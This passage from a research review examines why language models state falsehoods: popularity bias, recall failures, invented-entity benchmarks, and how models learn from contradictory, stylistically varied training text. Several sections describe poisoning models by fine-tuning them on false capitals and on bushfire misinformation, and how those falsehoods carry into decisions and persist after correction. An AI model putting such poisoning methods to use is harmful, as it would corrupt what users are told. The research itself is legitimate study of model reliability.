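$R$ covers only one kind of error, so the effect of size doesn't mean that larger models make more errors overall. The models in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters, and nobody can count the competing statements in the training text of the leading models. Still, the mechanism may account for some of the false references that the singleton theory doesn't easily explain. For example, when asked who wrote a paper called *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who co-wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws.

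### How popular the wrong answers are

If common facts often displace rare ones, wrong answers should tend to be more popular than the right ones. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Popular but Wrong* with questions about film directors, song performers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured the popularity of a person or city by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. In 40–70% of ChatGPT's (GPT-3.5) errors, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one. In 20–40%, the wrong answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the subject of the question more often than the right answer did, as when a model names a film's producer instead of its director.

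The lower end of the first range isn't evidence of a pull toward famous answers. If a model picked its wrong answers at random from the same pool as the right ones, about half would be more popular by chance. The median popularity of the answers also differs a lot between subjects:

| Question | Right answer | ChatGPT's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed this film? | 21 | 5 |
| Who performed this song? | 31.5 | 39 |
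| Where was this player born? | 75 | 186 |

The pull toward popular answers is clear for birthplaces, weak for songs and apparently absent for films, where the typical wrong answer was more obscure than the right one. Accuracy was also lowest on birthplaces, and Ni and colleagues suspect that models rely most on popular answers when their knowledge of a subject is weakest. This could happen without overshadowing, because more players presumably come from large cities than from small towns, which makes a big city a sensible guess for a model with no information about a player's birthplace.

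*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that overshadowing explains most errors about obscure subjects. It separates errors that follow from a model's associations with the subject from errors that don't. Llama-3-8B made the first kind mainly on popular subjects. On the least popular subjects, 1% of cases were errors of this kind and 5% were correct answers. A model probably needs to have learned something about a subject before its associations can cause errors.

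Models can also go wrong on facts that they recall correctly in isolation. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. They made many of these errors even though they answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to common associations outweighing rarer ones. Their mathematical argument for this is not very persuasive, because it assumes that the details in the prompt don't change the model's preference between the two candidates.

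### Right answers inside a model that answers wrongly

A model computes its next token in a series of layers, and researchers can try to decode the intermediate results. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, did this for Llama 2 on facts that it got right with one prompt and wrong with another. Llama 2 correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. When the prompt was a question about Barrow's professional field, it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information. Across the dataset, the right answer ranked first in at least one layer in about 31% of the failures, compared with 78% of the successes. This suggests that in most failures the model did not retrieve the fact at all.

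In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined eight small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted the right answer as readable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other cities. Their three decoding methods found readable answers in 23–42%, 33–43% and 27–31% of the failures, depending on the model. A control trained on random labels flagged 10–15%, so chance accounts for some of these. All three methods agreed on only 10–16% of the failures. The right answer is therefore probably present in a minority of failures, but the size of that minority depends on the decoding method.

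To appear in the output, the right token must also score higher than every competitor. In 67–82% of the failures, the model's average final state, taken over all the questions, already favoured the wrong token. This preference correlated with how common the tokens are in ordinary text. However, when Ruscio and Thompson removed the part of the final state associated with frequency, the right token scored highest in only 2–5% of the failures. The model seems to favour common words, but usually not by enough to explain the error by itself.

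Raising the right token's support to the level typical of the model's successes worked much better. The model then started with the right token in 83–92% of the failures, though it completed the whole answer correctly in only 31–38%. The method requires knowing the answer in advance, so it isn't a remedy. Its success also doesn't show that the model already had the answer, because it worked at least as well when the answer had not been readable.

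Better evidence for stored knowledge comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. Ruscio and Thompson copied internal activity from the successful run into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. This produced the right first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the activity came from a different question. They tested only 18 to 45 pairs per model. These figures come from a revised version of the paper, in which Ruscio and Thompson corrected a processing error and withdrew their claim that models fall into two types.

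### Questions about things that do not exist

Asking a model about things that don't exist shows how it answers when it has no knowledge to recall. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Delta Air train crash". They kept only those that never appear in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. They counted any answer that didn't decline the question as a hallucination. For instance, Gemma 3 12B placed the Delta Air train crash in North Tarrytown, New York.

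These are the hallucination rates on a sample of the invented terms for some of the 23 models:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
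| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |

Most models did well when Jung and Gonen asked directly whether the thing exists, and much worse when they asked what it means. Larger models were not always more cautious: Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B fabricated more than smaller models in their families on most questions. Reasoning models also fabricated more than most of the others. Reasoning itself may be a disadvantage when there is nothing to find, but these models differ from the others in many ways, and gpt-oss-20b fabricated less with medium reasoning than with low.

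Jung and Gonen also asked eight models about real things, some rare (at most 15 matches in Dolma) and some common (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented things had a correlation of 0.777 with the rate for rare things and only 0.306 with the rate for common ones. When the models declined to answer about invented or rare things, they tended to express uncertainty or suggest a different term, whereas for common things they more often accepted that the thing existed but said that the question didn't apply to it.

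The correlation concerns willingness to answer, not accuracy, and some of it may reflect that certain models decline more questions of every kind. It still suggests that models don't distinguish well between a fact they have stored but can't recall and one they never learned. This remains a guess, because Jung and Gonen did not test whether the models had encoded anything about the rare things.

### How recall failures fit with the singleton theory

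The singleton bound concerns questions that the training text never answers, while the facts in WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues' benchmark, all appear on Wikipedia. Many other sites copy Wikipedia, so even facts from rarely visited pages are probably seldom singletons. However, Calderon and colleagues did not count mentions, and page visits measure what people read rather than what the training text contains. They also caution that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts and that their findings may not hold elsewhere.

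The two explanations therefore probably apply to facts of different rarity. If no document gives a stranger's birthday, the model cannot have stored it, and no amount of thinking will recover it. If a few documents give it, the model may have stored it. The leading models have usually stored facts as rare as those in an obscure Wikipedia article, and their main difficulty is recalling them. The boundary also depends on the model, since the smallest Gemma 3 fails to store 85% of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro almost always stores.

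The singleton theory is compatible with recall failures, which add to the minimum error rate it sets. The incentive to guess is also the same whether a fact is missing or stored but cannot be recalled.

Researchers could locate the boundary by running the encoding and recall tests on facts whose mentions in the training data they can count. OLMo, an open model trained on Dolma, would be a natural choice. However, the version Jung and Gonen used has only 7 billion parameters, and a larger model might store facts from fewer mentions.

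## What a model learns from documents that contradict each other

Online sources often contradict each other. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, cite a study that found conflicting evidence in Google results for 25% of unambiguous factual questions. Search results differ from training data, but both draw on the web.

The simplest case is a corpus in which every mathematics problem appears twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the text marks which is right. Pretraining raises the probability of both, so a model that only matched frequencies would give half its probability to the right answer and half to wrong ones. How often it states a falsehood depends on whether the wrong answers agree with each other and on how the software turns probabilities into text.

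### When wrong answers cancel out

Suppose the wrong half is spread evenly over five different errors. The right answer has a probability of 50% and each error has 10%. Software that picks answers in proportion to their probability gives a wrong one half the time, but software that always takes the most probable answer (greedy decoding) never does. Most chatbots can be set anywhere between these extremes with a number called the temperature, $\tau$, which changes the probabilities to

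$$P_\tau(a) \propto P(a)^{1/\tau}.$$

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each answer, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If the right answer starts at 0.5 and five wrong answers start at 0.1 each, squaring gives 0.25 for the right answer and 0.01 for each wrong one. After rescaling, the right answer has a probability of 83%.

If half the documents are right and the other half all give the same wrong answer, the model's answers split 50/50 at every temperature. If the false version has a small majority, a low temperature makes it come up more often. A falsehood with 60% of the text would come up 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and every time under greedy decoding.

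Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the favourable case with sentences about invented people and places. They simulated writers who each knew a fixed share of the facts and got the rest wrong independently, then trained GPT-2 further on their output. With 100 writers who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model's most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time, because about 20 writers agreed on each true answer while the errors of the other 80 were scattered. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gave accuracy close to that of the individual writers, so the improvement came from choosing the most probable answer. *Transcendence* (2024) proved a similar result for a single source that is right some of the time and otherwise answers at random.

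Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, and a majority vote is unreliable when they do. They argue that a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. That is plausible for contract law or organic chemistry, but seems less so for a subject on which everyone has an opinion.

### Measuring a preference for truth

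None of this requires a model to favour the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on contradictory mathematics to find out whether training produces such a preference. The models ranged from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used models with up to 86 million. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears with one correct and one incorrect solution. For example, one problem is to simplify $3(2x+5) - 4x$. The correct solution gives $2x+15$, while an incorrect one has an error in the last step and gives $2x+11$.

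Krestnikov argues that the obvious test, checking whether a model gives the right solution to a problem a higher probability than a wrong one, is biased. In the example with five errors, a model that only copies frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each error 10%, so the right answer wins every comparison. Its share of the pair's combined probability also looks high, at 50/(50+10), or 83%.

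The remedy is to count all the wrong solutions that the program generating the errors could have written. For a problem $q$ with the correct solution $c$ and the set of possible wrong solutions $W$, the share that goes to the truth is

$$S = \frac{P(c \mid q)}{P(c \mid q) + \sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid q)}.$$

In the example this gives 50/(50+50), or 50%, as it should for a model with no preference. Krestnikov averages the share over many problems.

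### Scattered errors against one false rule

At 86 million parameters, the correct solutions held 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random. On the biased measures, the same models gave the correct solution a 77.6% share when it was compared only with the error that the corpus contained, and it won 87.4% of the paired comparisons. These measures overstate the preference for truth (the excess over 50%) by a factor of three to four.

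The preference disappeared when the errors followed one consistent rule for each type of problem. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so $a(b+c)$ becomes $ab+c$ and the problem above comes out as $2x+5$. With such rules, the correct solutions got about 49%. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter strings tend to get more probability.

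The difference also appeared in what the 86-million-parameter models wrote when they had to solve problems themselves:

| Task | Right after training with random errors | Right after training with a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | 79.5% | 56.5% |
| Factoring | 70.4% | 38.3% |
| Solving equations | 61.0% | 45.7% |

The 59% is less secure than it first appears. Krestnikov measured the truth's share against random errors in three series of models:

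| Parameters | Each problem has a right and a wrong solution | Each problem has only one solution, right or wrong | Test problems kept out of a larger corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 15.1% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 40.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 45.5% |

A model can score below 50% because it can't do the algebra, so a low score doesn't show that it prefers falsehood. In a related experiment, a model with 3.5 million parameters reached only about 64% even though its training text contained no false solutions. The last column shows that the preference at 86 million parameters did not appear in every setting. In that series, it appeared clearly only in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Models using the newer Qwen3 design scored 56.8% at 418 million parameters and 54.9% at 474 million.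 A GPT-2 model with 413 million parameters scored only 51.2%, so the design may matter as well as the size.

Part of the preference may also be an artifact of the formula, which leaves out any probability a model gives to strings the error program could never have written. Random errors are hard to imitate exactly, so a model that has learned them imperfectly could give some of their probability to such strings, which would raise the truth's share.

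One experiment went against the main result. Krestnikov built a series of corpora with increasingly complicated false answers. In the simplest, the errors followed a single rule, so by the reasoning above the truth should have had no advantage. But the model favored the true answer 55.6% of the time at 86 million parameters, and more than half the time at every smaller size. Krestnikov reports this as the one measured exception, so it would be too strong to say that consistent falsehoods are never filtered out.

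### The same test on Wikipedia

Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, either at random or consistently, and trained models on a mix of original and altered text. With consistent replacement, models preferred the original paragraph in 48.7% of pairs at 3.5 million parameters and 45.9% at 86 million. Each paragraph had only one false version, so the paired comparison is fair here. The result matches the one from mathematics.

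With random replacement, models chose the original in about 70% of pairs. That figure is impossible to interpret because so many different names could have appeared that a model with no preference would choose the original nearly every time. Krestnikov tried to fix this by adding up the probability of every possible false name, an average of 2,764 per paragraph. But under that measure, even models trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the true name no more than 5.6% of the probability. The Wikipedia test therefore supports the finding about consistent falsehoods but provides no evidence about scattered ones.

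### The effect of the ratio

When a falsehood is consistent, the more common version tends to win. Krestnikov varied the mix for the 3.5-million-parameter model:

| True to false text | Pairs in which the model preferred the consistent falsehood |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 52.8% |
| 40/60 | 72.2% |
| 30/70 | 85.3% |
| 20/80 | 90.4% |

These figures are shares of problems, not probabilities. A model that matched the training frequencies exactly would give the falsehood a 60% probability on every problem in the second row, so it would prefer the falsehood on all of them. The small model preferred it on fewer, presumably because it had learned both rules imperfectly.

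Scattered errors need a much larger majority to outweigh the truth. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with two or four different random errors for each correct solution. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 33.3% and 20% of the probability, respectively. When solutions of equal length were compared, the trained models gave it 40.9% and 31.4%. With four errors per correct solution, the remaining 68.6% was divided among about eight possible wrong solutions, so the correct one would often still be the most probable. These figures come from only two training runs per mix.

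### Does truth win because it compresses better?

The title of Krestnikov's paper refers to a hypothesis about why models learn correct answers rather than random errors. Predicting text well is closely related to compressing it, because a program that can predict the next symbol needs to store less. All the correct solutions follow from a few rules of algebra, but random errors follow no rule, so each has to be stored separately. If training favours compact descriptions, it should favour the truth over random errors, but not over an equally compact false rule.

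Krestnikov writes this as a sum of the information needed to describe a corpus that mixes a true system of rules, $T_1$, with a false one, $T_2$:

$$L(T_1) + L(T_2) + L(\{z_i\}) + \sum_i L(a_i \mid T_{z_i}).$$

$L$ is a length in bits. The first two terms are the lengths of the two sets of rules. The third is the number of bits needed to record which source, $z_i$, each answer $a_i$ came from, and the last is the number needed to record each answer once the source is known.

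The hypothesis can also be tested by varying the number of rules behind the false answers. Suppose the false side has $N$ short rules and picks one at random for each problem. Each rule is compact, but recording which rule applies to which problem takes $\log_2 N$ bits per false answer, or about 16,600 bits for 5,000 false answers and ten rules. The model should therefore favor the true answers more as $N$ rises.

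In paired comparisons, the model seemed to favor the truth more as the number of false rules grew. The 3.5-million-parameter model chose the correct solution 79.1% of the time with two false rules and 90.1% with ten. An earlier version of the paper took this rise as evidence for the hypothesis. But adding rules spreads the probability of false answers across more errors, so the truth beats any one error more easily whether or not the model prefers it. When Krestnikov counted all the possible errors, the truth's share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The series with increasingly complicated false answers gave a similar result at 86 million parameters. The truth's share was 55.6% for the simplest corpus and between 51% and 53% for the other three.

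Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that failed these checks and now treats both experiments as evidence against a measurable effect of compression. The same correction overturned the earlier version's finding that a model could favor the truth even when random errors outnumbered it four to one. That finding relied on pairwise comparisons. Only the later experiments at 86 million parameters, which count all the errors, support a weaker version of it.

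Krestnikov also measured compressibility directly by compressing the correct and incorrect solutions with gzip, a common file-compression program. Across nine conditions, a bigger gap in compressibility went with higher pair accuracy (a correlation of 0.67), but the result was not quite statistically significant. Adding rules also makes the false text more varied, which raises both the compressibility gap and pair accuracy. The hypothesis correctly predicts that one consistent falsehood does about as well as the truth, but so does plain frequency matching.

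### Falsehoods that are predictable from the question

Another experiment suggests that the deciding factor is whether a model can predict the false answer from the question. In one corpus, each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was off by an amount from a fixed table of ten, and one digit of the problem determined which amount applied. The comparison corpus had random errors. Krestnikov scored the models trained on each corpus against the same list of about 17 wrong answers per problem.

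For models between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the truth's share fell from about 55% with random errors to about 43% with the predictable ones. It rose back to around 50% when the choice of entry depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn.

The models still considered the correct answer about twice as probable as the particular wrong answer that the rule selected. These figures imply probabilities of roughly 43% for the correct answer, 20% for the selected wrong answer, and a bit over a third for the other wrong answers combined. Krestnikov also points out that the two corpora contained different problems, so some of the drop may reflect lower confidence in the correct answer.

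### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Unlike Krestnikov's models, which had learned nothing before training on contradictory documents, the eight open models in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) were already pretrained and had presumably learned the facts in question. Tian and Rizoiu trained them further on text that gave false capitals for some countries, and trained control models on matching text with the true capitals. The false text contained no trigger, a special phrase often used in research on corrupted training data to make the false behaviour appear.

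The falsehoods dominated the direct test, which compared how probable the true and false capitals were as completions of a simple statement. The false capital won in 95.8–100% of cases. Tian and Rizoiu then asked whether it would also affect a decision. In their game, a board shows eight cities, one of which is a country's capital. The model, which never sees the board, answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks a card from its answers. Here are the results for four of the models:

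| Model | False capital wins direct test | False capital picked in game (control → false training) | True capital picked in game (control → false training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

In all eight models, training on false information raised the rate of picking the false capital by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points. Accuracy usually fell by more, because the rule can pick a third city when true and false answers are mixed.

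Part of the gap between the direct test and the game arises because the game's rule can correct one wrong answer, so a falsehood has to affect several answers to change the outcome. But the smallest model already showed a gap on single questions. It picked the false capital 94.5% of the time when choosing directly among all eight cities, but favoured the false side only 42.4% of the time when a question separated the true capital from the false one, compared with 27–29% for the controls. The falsehood seems to have been tied to the form in which the model learned it, a statement naming a country's capital, and to have carried over poorly to yes-or-no questions.

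Models could also switch to a false answer even when they answered the direct question correctly. In one comparison, the two smallest Qwen models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 on which the larger model did. Training on the false capital had greatly reduced the true capital's lead in these cases but had not quite reversed it.

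That comparison also fits the pattern Krestnikov found for frequency. The training text for these two models contained both versions of each altered fact. When true and false statements were nearly equal in number, the false capital won the direct test in 54.5% of cases. When false statements outnumbered true ones by about two to one, it won in every case. The text added in this last stage of training evidently influenced the models' answers more than whatever they had learned about these capitals before.

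Tian and Rizoiu then trained a Qwen model on the true capitals to see whether this would repair the damage. When the false text had entirely replaced the true statements, the corrected model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but picked it in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from chance. Control models given the same correction picked it in 88.4%. The corrected model also rarely picked the false capital, and its yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative, so it had lost an ability rather than kept a hidden belief. When the training text had contained both versions, which is closer to contested coverage, most of the ability survived. Accuracy in the game was 88.8% before correction and 82.7% after.

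### The bushfire story

Tian and Rizoiu's second study used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for a range of fire offences and charged 24 of them for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on the posts, on corrected versions, or on unrelated text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

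In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the false posts wrote that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 answers from models trained on the corrected posts and 1 from models trained on unrelated text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and they produced 13 of the 15 false claims. Only seven of the claims gave the original figure of 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the claims.

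A model can learn a false claim from a document even if the document's numbers are correct. To test the effects of figures and descriptions separately, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that combined either the correct figure, 24, or the inflated one, 183, with a description of either charges or arrests. Passages that described arson arrests led to the false claim in 58.3% of answers with the correct figure and 66.7% with the inflated one. Passages that described charges never led to it with either figure.

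The models gave the inflated number less often as training went on, but the errors it caused persisted. Early in training, 22 of 48 replies about the number of people charged gave 183. By the end only 3 did, but many of the others had changed to 133. Tian and Rizoiu checked each reply against thresholds of 50 and 100, as someone might when deciding how to respond, and found that wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The false posts did not cause all of these, since models trained on unrelated text got 68 wrong and no model in any group ended up giving the correct figure of 24. The study covers a single story, with three training runs per condition.

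### What this implies for polarised subjects

On a polarised subject, each side usually tells its story consistently. If the experiments are a guide, training alone will do little to favour the true story, and the model's answer will depend heavily on which side has written more. Greedy decoding could then produce the same false answer every time, even if only a modest majority of the documents support it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) adds some support from larger models, in which consistency among documents did more than their apparent credibility to make the models learn a false claim.

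Whether false accounts agree with each other depends on the question. Conspiracy theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy variously blame the CIA, the Mafia or Cuba, so they contradict each other as well as the official account on who killed him. But they all imply that Lee Harvey Oswald did not act alone. A model trained on this material might therefore name Oswald as the killer and still deny that he acted alone.

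A false story can also conflict with other things a model has read, but it's unclear how much this helps the model reject it. Krestnikov built problems in which a consistent false rule clashed with checks from other areas of mathematics. Models then preferred the correct solution in 60–71% of pairs, up from around half. An earlier experiment placed observations next to the false rule's predictions, such as a count of 50 objects where the rule gave 40, but this made almost no difference. The rule was always wrong by a regular amount, and the models apparently learned the discrepancy as one more rule. People who believe a false story often have a standard explanation for the evidence against it, which may have much the same effect.

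The toy corpora also leave out cues that real documents contain. Nothing in Krestnikov's text marks a solution as wrong, whereas real accounts differ in style and speaker, and a model may learn to use these differences. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small model can learn to separate true statements from false ones if true statements tend to appear together. Mathematics also always has a correct answer to compare with, while sources on a political event may disagree about something nobody has established.

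It is also uncertain whether these results hold for much larger models. Krestnikov's largest model had about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and saw less than half of its training corpus. The preference for truth over random errors tended to grow with size, but truth never gained a clear advantage over the main consistent falsehoods. More training might not bring steady improvement either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models at different points in pretraining by showing them examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then asking about surprising truths and common misconceptions. For example, a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, which a model should accept if it had learned what is true but reject if it had learned what sounds true. As pretraining went on, the models switched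 back and forth between these two behaviours.

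## How style, speaker and source sway which version is learned

Real documents contain clues about who wrote them, unlike the text in Krestnikov's experiments. A model can predict the next words more easily if it knows what different writers tend to say, so pretraining pushes it to learn this.

Two accounts with equally many documents therefore need not have equal influence on an answer. If $k$ stands for a kind of author, the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ is

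$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_k P(k \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, k).$$

Suppose two groups each write half the documents about an event. The first group gives the true account 95% of the time and the second 10%. If nothing in a question points to either group, a model that follows the formula gives the true account a probability of 52.5%. If the question contains a phrase that the second group uses nine times as often as the first, the probability falls to 18.5%, even though the documents and the fact at issue are the same.

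### The persona hypothesis

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) call each source of text an agent, and a group of agents with shared features a persona. No agent is right about everything, so a model can learn a general difference between truth and falsehood only by connecting agents who are truthful on different subjects. They hypothesize that a model infers a persona from the prompt and answers accordingly, and that this works only if truthful agents have something in common, such as a formal style. The hypothesis concerns falsehoods that appear in the training text, not ones the model makes up.

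They tested the idea on artificial arithmetic. Each equation began with a symbol for its author. They gave each operator two possible meanings and randomly chose one as the true one. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning, addition, and 1 under its false meaning, subtraction. Authors A and B nearly always used the true meanings, while author C nearly always used the false ones. Four more authors, D to G, ranged from mostly using the false meanings to mostly using the true ones, but they used only three of the four operators in the training text.

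A small model trained on this text then had to complete the authors' equations for the fourth operator. It tended to give true answers for G, the most truthful author, and false ones for D, the least truthful. In a second version of the data, A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap, and this pattern disappeared. The model gave false answers even for G, because the author most similar to G was wrong about the fourth operator. Both versions contained the true answers, but in the second no group of authors was reliably right. Because the true meanings were chosen at random, the model can only have learned which authors agreed with one another.

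Joshi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers (probes) to read answers from the model's internal activity just before it completed an equation. The probes recovered the true answer 92–100% of the time and the false answer 79–96% of the time, whichever kind of author the equation named. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were much less accurate. The model apparently computed both answers and then gave the one that suited the author. If chatbots do the same, a chatbot that gives one side's false answer may also have computed the true one.

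The evidence from a real chatbot is weaker. Joshi and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Alpaca, an early open chatbot, while it read TruthfulQA questions, and trained probes to predict whether its answer would be true. The best probe scored about 65% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Its predictions improved as Alpaca read more of the question, which suggests that the question's style or assumptions affect the answer. But the highest accuracy they report is only about 70%, and always predicting a false answer would be right about 61% of the time, since that is the share of test questions Alpaca answered untruthfully.

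They then trained Alpaca further on answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. True answers rose from 39% to 74% after training on true answers and fell to 10% after training on false ones. Part of the rise may only reflect how often "no" is the right answer in TruthfulQA. On 83 misconceptions from another collection, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The effect of training on false answers seems to carry over to new subjects more reliably than the effect of training on true ones.

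### Formal style and agreement with other documents

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested how writing style affects which of two conflicting versions a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two incompatible biographies, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. For each person, five texts in one style presented the first version and five in another style presented the second. After training Llama 2 7B further on all the texts, they compared the probabilities it assigned to short statements of each version. If style had no effect, each style's version would be rated more probable about half the time.

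| First style vs second style | How often the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper vs novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report vs novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper vs social media | 60.7% |
| Correct vs poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report vs social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper vs scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media vs novel | 50.2% |

The preference varied widely by type of fact. The newspaper's version beat the novel's for 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. The preference persisted even when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching the style of the test. Among the Pythia models, the preference grew with size. It is not a preference for truth, because the people are invented and neither biography is true. A false story written as a news report would presumably get the same advantage.

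Li and colleagues suspect that models favour formal text because it tends to agree with other documents. To test this, they attributed the biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some people, extra documents with no named source supported one version or the other. For the rest, the model saw only the two conflicting reports. When the extra documents supported both groups equally, the model had no clear preference. When most of them supported the first group, the model favoured that group's reports even about people who had no extra documents.

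The effect also appeared when the two groups differed in whether a single newspaper's volume number was below or above 1,000, so it did not depend on recognising particular names. But the position of the source may matter. The model's internal activity no longer separated the two groups when the newspaper's name came at the end of each biography, presumably because a name that comes last cannot help predict the words before it.

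Agreement among documents could also override the preference for formal style. The preference for newspaper-style over novel-style biographies disappeared when further documents supported both equally, and it reversed when nine in ten supported the novel-style ones. A source can therefore gain influence when it agrees with the majority, even if the majority is wrong.

A source's past accuracy can also affect what a model later learns from it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a Pythia model on questions about famous people under made-up names, along with definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always matched the answers elsewhere in the data, and those with the second never did. The researchers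 then trained the model only on new definitions, with nothing to show which string was reliable. When the model answered questions about the new names, its answers agreed more with definitions that had the reliable string.

The effect was small, and there was an exception. When asked directly whom a new name stood for, the model did better on definitions with a string it had never seen than on those with the reliable string. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, though the model did better with the reliable string when they combined the two stages. They also tried strings that were usually, but not always, reliable or unreliable. If the link between string and reliability was strong enough, false definitions with the usually reliable string influenced the model more than true ones with the usually unreliable string.

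### How an internal signal for truth can form

A model can learn which documents are reliable from cues other than style. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a model on texts without stylistic cues, where the only sign of a text's reliability was whether neighbouring claims were true. Each text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random draws from the set of all attributes, $A$.

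A model that ignores the first claim can do no better than give the correct second attribute a probability of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}.$$

If it checks the first claim against what it has memorised, it can be confident about the second when the first is right and spread its probability widely when the first is wrong. With many possible attributes, this reduces the average cost of predicting the second attribute by

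$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is one bit if half the texts are true, about 0.08 bits if 99% are, and nothing if all are.

A model trained on texts that were 99% true memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but it took about 7,500 for a single direction in its internal activity to separate true texts from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues traced this linear signal to a comparison between the attribute the model had memorised and the one it had just read. When the two match, they largely cancel out and leave a shorter vector. A standard step that rescales vectors to a common length then turns this difference in length into a more confident prediction.

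The benefit depends on true claims occurring together. If the truth of one claim did not help predict the truth of the next, checking it would not help, and this account would give no reason for the signal to form. Ravfogel and colleagues tested a case in which every text was true, so checking had no benefit, and the signal did not form in the fully trained model. The arithmetic experiment is closer to the case where true claims do not occur together. Its probes for truthfulness were less reliable when no group of authors was consistently right.

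It is less clear how strongly true claims cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues found that about 2.1% of events in a labeled collection of news articles were marked "certainly false", and that pairs of these events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so the result shows that denials cluster within articles. It doesn't show whether errors do.

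Ravfogel and colleagues found better support in a test of Llama 3 8B, which they asked to complete simple statements about which language a person speaks. Putting two false statements before the one to be completed, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of 4.55. Moving the model's activity in the direction associated with truth tended to raise that probability again.

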